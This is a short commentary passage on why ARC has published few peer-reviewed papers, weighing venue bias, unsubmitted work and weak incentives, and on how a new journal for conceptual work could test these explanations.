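ARC could largely settle why it has few peer-reviewed papers by publishing a list of its submissions and rejections. If referees rejected its early work for lacking theorems, the venues were at least partly to blame. If ARC never submitted that work, dated drafts from 2022 and 2023 would show whether it had results and chose not to write them up.

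The new journal may provide evidence even if ARC doesn't. Its editors want conceptual work, pay their referees and hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission. They also list manuscripts under review on their website, so outsiders will be able to infer most rejections. If theory groups submit work that conferences would have refused, and specialists accept it, the lack of a suitable venue was an obstacle. If the editors reject most of it as too vague, the work itself is the problem. If few groups submit at all, even with language models to help with the writing, weak incentives will look more important than they do now. Groups with no connection to the journal would provide a better test than ARC, since Christiano has a personal reason to want it to succeed.
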